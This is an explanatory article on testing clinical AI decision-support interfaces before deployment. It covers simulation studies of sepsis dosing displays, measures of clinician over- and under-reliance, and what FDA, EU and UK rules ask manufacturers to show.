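# Human factors and simulation testing of clinical AI interfaces before deployment

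## What is tested before a clinical AI display goes live

Clinical decision support is software that uses fixed rules or an AI model to give a clinician advice, a risk estimate or an alert about a particular patient. Doctors and nurses receive an AI tool's output through its clinical AI interface, which may be a screen, an alert or a message. A hospital or manufacturer can test that interface with clinicians before anyone uses it on patients. This testing is part of human factors engineering, the practice of designing and testing products around how people see, think and act.

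One example from intensive care is the AI Clinician, a model built by a team at Imperial College London that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that occurs when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. In septic shock, its severe form, fluid through a drip no longer keeps the blood pressure up, so doctors add vasopressors, drugs that raise it by narrowing the blood vessels. Over 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, and the right balance of fluid and vasopressor is still debated, as *Artificial intelligence in health care* explains. The AI Clinician's bedside display shows two recommended doses for the coming hour: millilitres of fluid, and micrograms of noradrenaline (the vasopressor) per kilogram of body weight per minute. The doctor reads them and decides what to prescribe.

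### Two questions about one display

Testing whether the model is accurate requires different methods from testing whether clinicians who use it decide well, though the two questions are easy to confuse.

A model's accuracy can be tested without a clinician present. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* describes how the team ran the model over the records of 96,000 US patients and compared its choices with the doctors'. In 98% of cases, the model's choice matched or was better than the doctors'. This figure relies on an estimate of what the model's doses would have done, because the records hold only the outcomes of doses that doctors gave. Even if the figure is right, it describes the model on its own, whereas the display leaves the prescription to the doctor.

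*Using Clinical Simulation to Evaluate AI-Enabled Decision Support* (Lyell, Lustig and colleagues, 2023) divides the path from AI output to patient outcome into five stages. The clinician uses the tool, considers its output along with the history and test results, makes a decision, and may change the treatment, and the patient may do better as a result. At any stage, correct output can fail to influence care, and wrong output can go uncorrected.

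In a small experiment, 34 medical students in their last two years of training diagnosed patients from a short description and a chest X-ray, in some cases with AI findings beside the image. The researchers had written these findings themselves, without running a model. The instructions warned the students that the tool was occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check it. The students got 60% of diagnoses right without the AI, 81% with correct findings and 49% with incorrect ones.

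A little arithmetic shows why the model's accuracy cannot stand in for the result. If *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the students' accuracy with it is

81% × *p* + 49% × (1 − *p*).

With a tool that is right 90% of the time, students would therefore be right about 78% of the time. Two of the three numbers in that calculation describe the students and can only come from an experiment with people. The calculation also makes the large assumption that students would treat rare errors as they treated errors in this study, where half of the advice was wrong.

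Deploying a clinical AI system after testing it only on past records may harm patients. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) cites an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on past records but worsened outcomes once it was in use.

Sepsis displays are harder to test because no one knows the correct dose of fluid for a given patient at a given hour, whereas a radiologist can check what a chest X-ray shows. Festor and colleagues, who tested a display of this kind with doctors in a mock ward, therefore called a recommendation unsafe only if it gave far too much or far too little of either drug. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, on the same experiment, reports 93% agreement with those ratings among the doctors who piloted the cases. This is a sensible workaround, though the experiment could detect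 doctors accepting a dangerous dose but not a slightly worse one.

### Seven kinds of test, from the desk to the ward

Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, compare the stages of evaluating a medical AI system with those for a new drug. The AI stages are evaluation on stored data, a silent run in the hospital, early use on a small scale, and a large comparative trial. Vasey and colleagues also note that few clinical studies of AI report on human factors. Interface tests take place alongside these stages and are listed below roughly from least to most like real work.

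In an expert inspection, specialists in interface design go through the tool's actual screens without clinicians and predict where a doctor or nurse would have trouble. In a heuristic evaluation, they check the interface against a list of general design rules. *Assessing the Usability of a Clinical Decision Support System* describes a heuristic evaluation of a nursing tool before a national randomized trial, in which experts scored the tool on each of ten rules from 0 (no problems) to 4 (usability catastrophe). In a cognitive walkthrough, the specialist performs the user's task one action at a time. *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, on IBM's cancer-treatment adviser Watson for Oncology, lists four questions to ask at each step: can the user identify the next step, identify the action that completes it, carry out that action correctly, and understand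 the feedback?

In a think-aloud session, a real clinician works through a written patient case on the tool's real screens, saying what they are thinking at each click. *Usability Testing of a Complex Clinical Decision Support Tool*, an emergency department study, reports that the method found surface problems and barriers to adoption but missed hindrances that arise in real time.

A vignette experiment also presents cases on a screen to real clinicians, but its aim is to measure their decisions under controlled conditions, with and without the AI. (A reader study does the same with real medical images, read as an exercise with no patient waiting on the answer.) *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed doses of fluid and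 vasopressor for sixteen sepsis cases. Each case came with no extra information, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI dose, or an AI dose with an explanation. With the AI dose on screen, fluid prescriptions differed from the no-information baseline by 90 ml/h on average. The doctors spent around 80 seconds on a case, and no case changed in response to the treatment, which the paper lists as a limitation.

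High-fidelity simulation also recreates the room. It uses a real clinician and the monitors and paper charts found on a ward, but the patient is a mannequin and the colleagues follow a script. At Imperial, 38 doctors each did a ward round of six such patients, with a researcher playing the bedside nurse. The researchers again chose the doses shown on the AI screen, and there was no time pressure, which is a fairly big omission for a simulation of intensive care.

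In a near-live test, the clinician, the workplace and the software are real, and an actor plays the patient. *Design and implementation of electronic health record integrated clinical prediction rules (iCPR)* describes a near-live test of a rule-based tool, without AI, that estimates the risk of strep throat or pneumonia. Eight primary care clinicians each saw a trained actor in a clinic office, in sessions of 25 to 45 minutes, while study staff supplied the physical examination findings. *Exploring the feasibility of an artificial intelligence based clinical decision support system* reports the same kind of test for an AI melanoma detector, a skin microscope on a mobile phone, which fifteen Swedish primary care doctors used during a simulated consultation. A near-live test has the clinic's own room, a working tool and a patient who can go off on a tangent, but a mock intensive care unit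 has the machinery, so it is debatable which is closer to real work.

The silent trial differs from the other tests in that it uses real patients, data and hospital systems but hides the output from the clinicians giving care. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, list what hospitals can learn from it, including how the model performs locally, whether its connection to hospital systems works reliably, and where to set the thresholds for risk categories. It therefore tests accuracy in conditions very close to practice, but not how clinicians respond to the output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, which reports a recent example from the UK's National Health Service (NHS), counts it as a safety advantage that hiding the output eliminated the risk of automation bias, the tendency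 to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Hiding the output also meant that the trial could not measure automation bias.

Silent trials could examine more of how people interact with AI than they do now. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 trials from 2015 to 2025, which overwhelmingly report technical measures of the model and relatively little about human-computer interaction. As of February 2026, hospitals had no formal guidelines for running such trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, which announced the review's publication.

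Live observation comes last. Clinicians treat real patients with the tool switched on, and the only artificial element is that they know they are being watched or recorded. In *Live Usability Testing of Two Complex Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Richardson, Feldstein and colleagues (2019) recorded six visits with the rule-based strep and pneumonia tools, which had already been through think-aloud and near-live sessions. The clinicians did not follow the sequence the designers had planned in any of the six visits. The sample was very small, with only three clinicians, but they used the tool more than average and so would have been expected to be the most likely to follow the plan. Researchers can also observe a ward before a tool exists. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, two researchers joined six critical care teams on their morning rounds to learn how doctors already reason about sepsis.

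Developers can combine several kinds of testing. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, a public summary of a study of the Imperial model, describes a plan to start with simulation, then run a silent stage in two NHS trusts (the bodies that run public hospitals), and then show clinicians the recommendations. According to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the registry entry for the follow-up study, off-duty intensive care doctors looked at batches of patient data during the silent stage, so the model got some human scrutiny without affecting anyone's care. The follow-up puts the model on bedside computers in four intensive care units.

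### Reliance as a set of rates

Reliance is how far a clinician's decision follows the AI's advice. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure by asking people about it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people can trust a system highly simply because it tends to agree with them.

To measure reliance properly, researchers need to record each clinician's decision before seeing the advice, the advice itself, and the clinician's decision afterwards for every case. If the right answer is also known, they can calculate how often clinicians were right to follow or reject the advice.

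| Measure | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Override rate | recommendations the clinician dismissed or departed from ÷ all recommendations |
| Over-reliance | wrong recommendations the clinician followed ÷ all wrong recommendations |
| Under-reliance | right recommendations the clinician rejected ÷ all right recommendations |
| Switch fraction | cases where the clinician changed to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the two differed at first |
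| Relative AI reliance | changes from a wrong answer to the AI's right one ÷ all cases with the clinician wrong at first and the AI right |
| Relative self-reliance | right answers the clinician kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with the clinician right at first and the AI wrong |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the last three measures, which address a flaw in the simpler rates. If a doctor would have given too much fluid anyway and the AI recommends the same excess, the over-reliance rate counts this as over-reliance even though the advice changed nothing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts over-reliance only when a person starts out right, gets wrong advice and changes their mind. The field hasn't settled on one definition. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the broad approach and ten the narrower one. Twenty of the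 22 tested laypeople or crowd workers, so these measures have been used much less with professionals.

Doses need something finer than followed or rejected. Festor and colleagues, borrowing from earlier work on how people take advice, used a ratio:

advice influence = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a doctor first wants 100 ml/h, sees a recommendation of 200 and settles on 150, the score is (150 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.5, meaning the advice moved the dose halfway to the recommendation. A score of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it fully. Scores can fall outside that range if the doctor overshoots the advice or moves away from it, and there is no score when the first dose equals the recommendation, since the denominator is then zero. The score does not depend on whether the recommended dose was a good one. *Measuring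 and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists the same kind of measure as "weight of advice" and notes that it only describes what people do.

The example also shows that "override" is hard to define for a dose. Under a strict count, a dose of 150 is an override of a recommended 200, but under a count with some tolerance it might not be. Festor and colleagues avoided this by asking the doctors directly whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to administer it.

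Hospitals tend to have the override rate and little else, and taken alone it's close to uninterpretable. Write *w* for the share of recommendations that are wrong. Then

override rate = *w* × (1 − over-reliance) + (1 − *w*) × under-reliance.

The override rate alone does not show how well clinicians use a tool. Clinicians who override 30% of its recommendations are using it perfectly if it is wrong 30% of the time and those are exactly the recommendations they reject. If the tool is never wrong, every override rejects good advice. If it is wrong 30% of the time but clinicians override without regard to whether the advice is right, they accept 70% of the bad advice.

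In an experiment, researchers choose the share of recommendations that are wrong, *w*, and they set it high because they can learn little about how people handle errors from a test with few of them. In the Imperial mock ward, for instance, doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The overall rate was about 47% only because the researchers had made a third of the recommendations unsafe.

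On a working ward, nobody knows how often the AI's advice is wrong until someone reviews the cases, and for sepsis doses even that judgement is open to argument. The software can log every prescription that departs from the recommendation, but not the dose the doctor had in mind before looking at the screen. The hospital could make doctors enter that dose first, but this would change the way of working that the log is meant to measure.

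## What regulators ask manufacturers to show

A company that wants to sell the sepsis display in the United States has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices there. The FDA's human factors questions are mostly about use errors, such as a doctor misreading the dose or acting on the wrong patient's. How far doctors ought to follow a dose they have read correctly comes up much less, and mainly in a document that is still a draft. (Some decision support escapes device regulation altogether, though a dose recommendation for a patient in shock, with reasoning the doctor can't check, is an unlikely candidate.)

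FDA has two guidance documents on human factors. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026) covers how to design and test an interface. It is dated 3 August 2026 and revises a 2016 text. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026) covers how much of that work a company sends to the agency. It came out on 29 May 2026 and applies to submissions that arrive from 1 August.

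Neither document is binding. In FDA guidance, "should" marks a recommendation, and a company may take another approach if it meets the law. The legal duty comes from the FDA's quality management regulation, which incorporates the international standard ISO 13485 and so requires manufacturers to include usability in their design requirements. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a July briefing for manufacturers, adds that the agency neither exempts any type of device from human factors work by definition nor prescribes it for any.

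### From a list of tasks to a test of the finished screen

Manufacturers first describe who will use the device, where, and through what interface. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the edition that the August revision updates, lists user characteristics to consider, including experience with similar devices, emotional state and willingness to learn a new device. It also lists conditions in the place of use, including poor light, noise, clutter, and several models of the same device in one room. The interface includes everything the user sees, hears or touches, as well as the labelling and training. The users of the sepsis display might be a consultant on the morning round and a tired trainee at three in the morning, in a room with alarms sounding and infusion pumps stacked beside the bed.

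Next comes the use-related risk analysis, a table that goes through the user's tasks one by one. For each task the manufacturer writes down what the user could do wrong, what harm could follow and how the design guards against it. A task is critical if doing it wrongly, or not doing it, could cause serious harm. Fiala and Maiorana (2026), in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, the slides for the July briefing, show the recommended format. Here is a shortened version with invented entries for a sepsis display:

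| User task | Possible use error | Possible harm | Critical? | Risk control | How to test the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check which patient and hour the doses are for | Acts on an old recommendation | Too much or too little vasopressor | Yes | Name and time beside the doses; old doses disappear | Simulated ward round |
| Read the noradrenaline dose | Mistakes the unit or the decimal place | Dangerously high or low blood pressure | Yes | Unit beside the number | Simulated ward round |
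| Judge whether the dose suits this patient | Accepts a dangerous dose | Fluid overload, or shock that goes on untreated | Yes | Training that warns that the model can be wrong | Question about what to do when in doubt |

The FDA decides whether a task is critical by the severity of the potential harm, not its probability, because the probability of use errors is very hard to determine and many are discovered only by watching people use the device. This approach is sensible for a misplaced decimal point but suits a dosing display less well, because a model that leads doctors to give slightly too much fluid to thousands of patients could do a lot of damage without any single prescription looking seriously harmful.

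The bottom row of the table is the one that matters for reliance, but manufacturers are not required to include it. The 2016 edition defines a use error as something the user does, or fails to do, that the manufacturer did not expect. The result must also be one the user did not expect, must cause harm or have the potential to, and must not be due solely to a device failure. Suppose a doctor believes a recommendation for far too much fluid and prescribes it. If the manufacturer listed "judge whether the dose suits this patient" as a task, the prescription is a use error on a critical task. But if the manufacturer assumed that doctors would follow the display, the doctor did what was expected and the error is attributed to the model. Whether over-reliance counts as a use error can therefore depend on how the manufacturer words its task list.

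Under-reliance fits even less well. A doctor who rejects a good dose recommendation has used the display as intended, because the decision was always the doctor's. The 2016 edition counts compromised medical care as harm, so a manufacturer could include rejected good advice, though manufacturers seem to have little reason to do so.

The FDA also ranks design changes above changes to the label or training, which are usually less effective because a label may not be at hand and training depends on memory. The control for accepting a dangerous dose in the table above is therefore one of the weaker ones. The medical students in the experiment by Lyell and colleagues had read a warning of this sort, and incorrect findings still misled them.

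During development, the team runs formative tests, in which users try early versions of the interface, for example in think-aloud sessions. These tests aim to find weaknesses and use errors that the team had not predicted. They have no pass mark, and a session that reveals many problems can be especially useful. The team adds its findings to the risk table, so the list of critical tasks may grow as the design matures.

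Manufacturers run the human factors validation test last, on the final design. Representative users carry out the critical tasks in realistic conditions, with at least 15 people from each distinct user group, which is enough to catch common errors but not rare ones. The tasks should follow the order of normal work. If a task depends on knowledge, the tester can ask a question instead of observing an action. Participants should not think aloud at this stage, because doctors don't do so on a ward.

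For each use error, the manufacturer asks why it happened. Suppose two of fifteen doctors read the noradrenaline dose as millilitres per hour, the unit on the pump. If they say afterwards that they never noticed the unit, the design is at fault, and the manufacturer should change the screen and test again. If the cause was a quirk of the mock pump, the manufacturer can argue that the error would not happen on a ward. The analysis is qualitative, and the FDA sets no error rate below which a device passes, so the manufacturer and the FDA must still agree on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

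The August revision left all this largely unchanged. Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, reports three changes from the FDA's own revision history: updated definitions, a shorter section on documentation, and the deletion of the old template for the final report, which is now in the submission guidance. The new definition of "abnormal use" could matter for AI. It now means a conscious, deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and that the manufacturer can't reasonably prevent through the interface. If a doctor approves every dose without looking at the patient, a company might want to call that abnormal use and leave it out of its analysis. That argument looks weak to the extent that automation bias is not a conscious choice.

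### Decision Points A to D

Manufacturers do all of that work internally. The May guidance sorts submissions into three categories according to how much of it the FDA wants to read. In 2016 the agency proposed a list of high-priority device types, and in December 2022 it replaced the list with a draft flowchart in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2022). Under that flowchart, the submission for any new device with a critical task had to include a validation test. The final version adds one more question before that requirement applies.

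| Decision point | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Is this a change to an existing device, or a new one that borrows the interface and human factors evidence of the company's own marketed device? | Go to B | Go to C |
| B | Does the interface, the intended users, uses or environment, the training or the labelling change? | Go to C | Category 1 |
| C | Does a new device have critical tasks, or does a change add or affect any? | Go to D | Category 2 |
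| D | Given the interface's history of use, its complexity and the existing risk controls, should the FDA see validation test data? | Category 3 | Category 2 |

For Category 1, the manufacturer submits a conclusion and a short summary. For Category 2, it adds a description of the users, setting, training and interface, a summary of known use problems, and its reasons for leaving out validation data. Category 3 requires the full report, including the risk analysis, earlier evaluations and validation test.

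The sepsis display reaches Point D. It is a new device, so the answer at A is no unless the company already sells something with a similar screen. B does not apply because it only concerns changes. At C, reading and acting on a vasopressor dose is clearly a critical task. Point D requires judgement, and a manufacturer could argue it either way.

The company would argue for Category 2 on the grounds that the screen shows only two numbers, in units that intensive care doctors use every day. The doctor decides, and the nurse programmes the pump as before. The FDA's example of a new device that avoids Category 3 is a blood lancet, a small blade for pricking the skin, which involves critical tasks but has a simple design much like others that have been on the market for many years. The company would say that a dose on a monitor is hardly more complicated.

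The case for Category 3 looks stronger. An AI that recommends vasopressor doses hour by hour has no long record of safe use. humanfactors.ca's *Decision Point D and Other Changes*, a consultancy's account of the guidance, lists novel technology and more severe possible harm among the circumstances that favour testing. The main risk control is the doctor's judgement, but in Imperial's mock ward, doctors let through about one in six of the unsafe recommendations. A company that relies on doctors' judgement should therefore have to show that this control works with its own display.

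Complexity is the least clear of the three criteria. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, quotes the guidance's description of a complex interface, which mentions programming, monitoring and systems with many steps. The sepsis display is simple by that description, but the hard part of using it is deciding whether to believe it, which a count of steps doesn't measure. At the July briefing, FDA staff declined a manufacturer's request to define complexity, partly because AI and adaptive algorithms keep changing what counts as complex. They also said that the three criteria have no fixed order of importance and carry different weights for different devices. A reviewer could therefore treat the sepsis display as complex, and the company could disagree.

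Specialists differ on what Point D will do in practice. Strochlic (2026), in *Key Updates in the Final FDA Guidance*, writes that her consultancy had already often argued successfully against new validation tests, and that the FDA has now formalised that route. Lenz, a regulatory expert at a law firm, is more cautious. In her experience, FDA reviewers expect to see the results of human factors studies, so a company that leaves them out should be ready to hand them over. She also thinks more devices may need a test, because the FDA now asks every applicant for a human factors category on the electronic submission form.

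The categories determine what manufacturers submit, not what they test. FDA staff confirmed at the briefing that a Category 1 device faces the same standard of validation testing as a similar one in Category 3. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a thin submission whether the company skipped the tests. Manufacturers should keep their records either way, and Lenz expects that inspectors may look at them more closely.

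### A better algorithm behind the same screen

The FDA's main example of Category 1 is an AI device. A company that already sells software for detecting lesions in the digestive tract improves the detection algorithm and changes nothing on the screen. This is a modification at Point A, but nothing on the list at Point B has changed, so the company needs only a brief statement. Fiala and Maiorana provide two short paragraphs of sample wording, which conclude that the change doesn't affect the interface, labelling or training and that no new human factors test data are necessary.

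There is a good argument for not repeating usability testing when the algorithm changes but the interface doesn't. Doctors who knew how to use the old version know how to use the new one, since the markings, menus and warnings are the same. Another round of testing would probably find the same use errors in the same places, and it would delay an improvement that could find more disease. Manufacturers still test the new algorithm's accuracy, but they report it in the performance section of the submission.

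The argument against it is that doctors have something to relearn even when the screen looks identical, namely how often the software is wrong. A simple model shows what could happen. Let *s* be the share of lesions that the software marks, and suppose that doctors confirm 95% of those. Let *m* be the share that doctors find by themselves among the lesions that the software misses. Together they find

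95% × *s* + *m* × (1 − *s*).

Suppose the old version of the software marks 85% of lesions, and doctors accept 95% of those marks and catch 60% of the lesions it misses. Together they find about 90%. The new version marks 92%, which raises the total to about 92% if doctors stay as watchful. If they look less carefully because the software seldom misses anything, and catch only 45% of its misses, about half of the improvement is lost. If they catch less than about 29%, they find fewer lesions with the new version than with the old one.

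The calculation shows that the algorithm's accuracy alone isn't enough to determine how much of the improvement reaches patients. It doesn't show that updates usually backfire, because the numbers are made up and the drop that would wipe out the whole gain is steep. If an update removes false alarms, the benefit may also arrive late or never, because doctors who learned to dismiss the old version's markings may go on dismissing the new version's.

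A usability test would be a poor way to settle this. Fifteen doctors working through critical tasks in an afternoon can't reveal a shift in watchfulness that develops over months, and a small difference in detection would take far more cases to measure. So the FDA is probably right that repeating the validation test would add little. The missing evidence is a comparison of doctors using the old version with doctors using the new one, which the Category 1 statement doesn't require.

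The example also depends on the labelling staying the same. In its draft guidance on AI, described next, the FDA recommends printing the device's accuracy in the labelling. A company that follows this advice would have to change the figures after an update, and changed labelling is a "yes" at Point B. At Point C, the company would then have to say whether the new accuracy affects a critical task. The update would probably fall into Category 2, as in another FDA example, where an implanted pump with a larger reservoir needed new labelling but its doses and programming stayed the same. Even so, the company would have to explain in writing why the change in accuracy doesn't alter what the doctor has to do, which the short statement doesn't cover.

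### The draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

FDA comes closer to asking about reliance in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) than in either of the two final guidances. The document was issued on 7 January 2025 and was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has made finishing it one of its top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. Until it is final, manufacturers can read it as a sign of what reviewers may ask.

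Its Appendix D deals with devices that don't need a human factors validation report because they have no critical task. The FDA suggests that companies may still evaluate the usability of these devices, including whether users "consistently and correctly receive, understand, interpret, and apply information" as well as whether they avoid slips. The general human factors guidance concentrates on serious harm, but a company with an AI device may have to address any risk from misuse, including misinterpretation.

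The reason the FDA gives is that users often can't check an AI's reasoning for themselves. A doctor can follow a simple decision tree, but may not be able to understand the basis of a deep neural network's recommendation even with full information about its inputs and weights. The appendix lists four circumstances that make misinterpretation more likely:

- the user has little training in reading a model's output
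- the situation calls for urgent action
- the model has no evident biological mechanism
- the model changes through successive updates

Septic shock is extremely urgent, and a sepsis display could easily meet the other three items as well. The item about updates is also hard to reconcile with the lesion detector case. One FDA document lists a changing model as a reason for concern about interpretation, while another calls for only a short statement when the model changes but the screen does not.

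Under the draft, a company that uses such an evaluation to support a risk control should set its protocol and analysis plan in advance and justify the method. For complex devices, the draft suggests a small clinical study that records how users interpreted the AI's output and what they did next. This would provide most of the evidence needed to measure reliance. To calculate rates of over-reliance and under-reliance, the study would also need to establish which outputs were correct, but the draft doesn't spell this out.

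The draft's other addition concerns what it calls the human-device team. For some devices, the important test is whether the software's output matches the expected one. For a tool that advises a doctor, it may be whether the doctor does at least as well with the tool as without it. The FDA's example is medical imaging, where reader studies typically provide the main evidence for tools that aid a decision.

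A better team result can hide inappropriate reliance on the tool. The medical students' estimated 78% with a mostly accurate tool is a clear gain on the 60% they managed alone, but a submission that reports only the 78% would leave out how much worse they did when the tool was wrong. Reporting the cases where the tool was right separately from those where it was wrong would take the manufacturer very little extra work.

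The draft also encourages companies to tell users more about the model, citing a finding that suitable information more than doubles people's willingness to use a device. That is an odd argument in a safety document, since willingness to use a tool doesn't show that people follow it at the right times. Elsewhere the FDA is more careful, warning that badly designed explanations and visualisations can significantly mislead users and asking companies to test those as well.

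Generative AI, which writes text and may give a different answer to the same question each time, will probably get its own rules. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper to gather comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI before they reach the market (FDA, 2026). Taylor reports that the agency also plans to issue draft guidance in the coming year.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

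The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce, as far as possible, the risk of use errors caused by a device's ergonomics or the place where people use it. Manufacturers commonly show this by following IEC 62366-1, an international standard on usability engineering. As in the FDA's process, they describe the users and the setting, identify the use scenarios that could lead to harm, improve the interface through formative evaluation, and run a summative evaluation, the standard's name for the validation test. The resemblance is partly deliberate, as the FDA's 2022 draft takes several definitions from the standard, and Research Collective reports that the August revision brings the general guidance even closer to it.

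The standard defines use error more broadly than the FDA did in 2016. Its definition covers anything the user does or fails to do that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected, even if there is no potential for harm. A doctor's acceptance of a dangerous dose would more easily count as a use error under this definition, since the manufacturer presumably didn't intend that result. But the manufacturer still chooses the test scenarios, so the test covers wrong advice from the AI only if the manufacturer includes a scenario for it.

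In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) updated its own human factors guidance in 2021. The guidance isn't binding and describes much the same cycle of analysis, formative testing and summative testing. It covers devices in general, from inhalers to infusion pumps, and sets no separate test for how far clinicians follow an algorithm.

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these texts that names automation bias in law. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI, which includes AI medical devices that need assessment by an outside body, to design their systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it.

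As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act applied its human oversight duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as 2 August 2028. Under either date, manufacturers don't have to meet these duties yet. Article 14 describes what the design must make possible but not how to measure it. A company could point to an override button and a paragraph on automation bias in the manual, but to show whether the oversight works, it would have to test how often doctors catch deliberately wrong advice.

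| Text | Standing for a medical device in December 2026 | Evidence about use errors | Evidence about reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA general guidance | Recommendation | Yes, through the validation test | Only if the manufacturer lists judging the advice as a task |
| FDA submission guidance | Recommendation | Test results in Category 3, a rationale or summary otherwise | None requested separately |
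| FDA draft on AI | Draft | Yes, including errors of interpretation | In part: what users did with the output, and results with and without the AI |
| IEC 62366-1 | Voluntary standard | Yes, through the summative evaluation | Only if the manufacturer writes scenarios with wrong advice |
| MHRA guidance | Recommendation | Yes, through summative testing | None requested separately |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Law that does not yet apply to devices | Design must allow correct interpretation | Design must let users resist automation bias; no test prescribed |

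## Usability tests with small groups of clinicians

In a formative test, usually four to about 25 clinicians each try the tool for about half an hour, and the team lists things to fix. A group that size can reveal that a label misleads people, but it can't show how often doctors will accept a dangerous dose, mainly because there are too few participants to estimate a rate precisely.

### Inspections by specialists

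Before clinicians test an interface, specialists can look for obvious faults in a heuristic evaluation, which usually takes three or more evaluators. *Leveraging large language models for heuristic usability assessment of medical software* (Court, Smit and colleagues, 2026) lists the 14 design rules usually applied to medical devices, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2003. For example, the system should always show its current state, and users should be able to undo an action. The evaluators rate each fault from 0 to 4 and merge their lists. On the sepsis display, an evaluator might object that nothing shows when the model last ran.

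The ratings depend a lot on who gives them. Court and colleagues asked the developers of a radiotherapy planning program and 13 people at a users' meeting to rate the same 26 suggested improvements. For three of the suggestions, four or five of the 13 gave a 3 or 4, which marks a fault as a high priority, while the developers rated all three at 0. One of the three was a request for upload logs. Users could already get adequate logs by asking for them, but some seem not to have known this.

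Before a cognitive walkthrough, the team writes down who the user is, their goal and the correct sequence of actions. A specialist then goes through the sequence and looks for steps where that user would get stuck.

For example, a trainee who wants to start noradrenaline at the recommended dose opens the patient's page, checks the time of the recommendation, reads the dose, works out the pump rate and programmes the pump. The specialist would probably record a failure at the fourth step, working out the rate, if the display gives micrograms per kilogram per minute and the pump is set in millilitres per hour. The method works well when a task has a correct sequence. It is little help in judging whether the doctor should believe the dose, because the specialist has no correct action to compare with.

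### From spoken comments to a list of fixes

Morgan, Pletch and colleagues (2023), in *Developing and testing the usability, acceptability, and future implementation*, describe a think-aloud procedure in detail. They tested a one-page guide, with no AI in it, that helps primary care staff talk to patients about exercise, sitting and sleep. Twenty-six staff tried it over video calls. Each session began with an unrelated warm-up task so the participant could practise talking while working. The facilitator then put the guide on the screen, handed over control of the mouse and read out a scenario. The participant worked through it for five to ten minutes while software recorded the screen and voice and the facilitator took notes. The participant then used the guide again with a trained student playing the patient, and the session ended with an interview.

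Researchers then have to turn hours of transcripts into a list of design changes. *Usability testing of a user-centered clinical decision support tool about asymptomatic bacteriuria* describes this process for a tool used for suspected urinary infections in older adults. The team sorted the transcripts under four headings chosen in advance: navigation, wording, the recommendations themselves and layout. They added codes as new kinds of comment appeared, grouped the codes into clusters and ranked the resulting design changes. Two clusters concerned errors in the algorithm's logic and the accuracy and safety of its antibiotic recommendations, so clinicians who think aloud can catch clinical mistakes as well as interface problems.

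*Usability Testing of a Complex Clinical Decision Support Tool* illustrates the last step, turning users' comments into changes to the tool. Four emergency residents worked through paper cases using a rule-based, non-AI calculator that estimates the risk of a blood clot in the lung.

| What the residents said | What the team decided |
|---|---|
| The calculator takes too many clicks | Fill in some boxes automatically from the patient's record |
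| It's unclear where to find it or when it will appear | Offer it permanently in the side panel |
| There's nowhere to explain a decision | Add a box for comments |

Three residents then used the revised calculator with actors as patients. Two of them saw an intermediate-risk patient, and both overrode the calculator's recommendation to order a blood test first, judging the risk to be high and ordering a CT scan. This is useful to know before launch, but two residents can't show how common such overrides would be.

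In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026) tested mock-ups for a planned AI system that will recommend ventilator settings in intensive care. They showed the mock-ups to four doctors in one group session and four nurses in another, so that the doctors wouldn't sway the nurses. A moderator asked questions that had right answers, such as which measurement had contributed 80% to the recommendation, and then let the group discuss what they thought of the screen.

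The sessions quickly revealed a misleading label. An "outlier warning" was supposed to mean that the model had received an unusual input, but the doctors thought that colleagues would mistake it for an abnormal patient result and proposed "input warning" instead. Doctors also asked for a message when there was no warning, while nurses wanted the space left empty. Nurses found the detailed explanations excessive, but the doctors mostly liked them.

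One explanation was a set of simple if-then rules that approximated the model's reasoning. Three of the four doctors rated it easy to understand, but all four rated it unsuitable for clinical work, a problem that a comprehension test alone would have missed. One wrote "false security" on the form. The doctors worried that the rules made the model look simpler than it was and that inexperienced staff might learn incorrect medicine from them.

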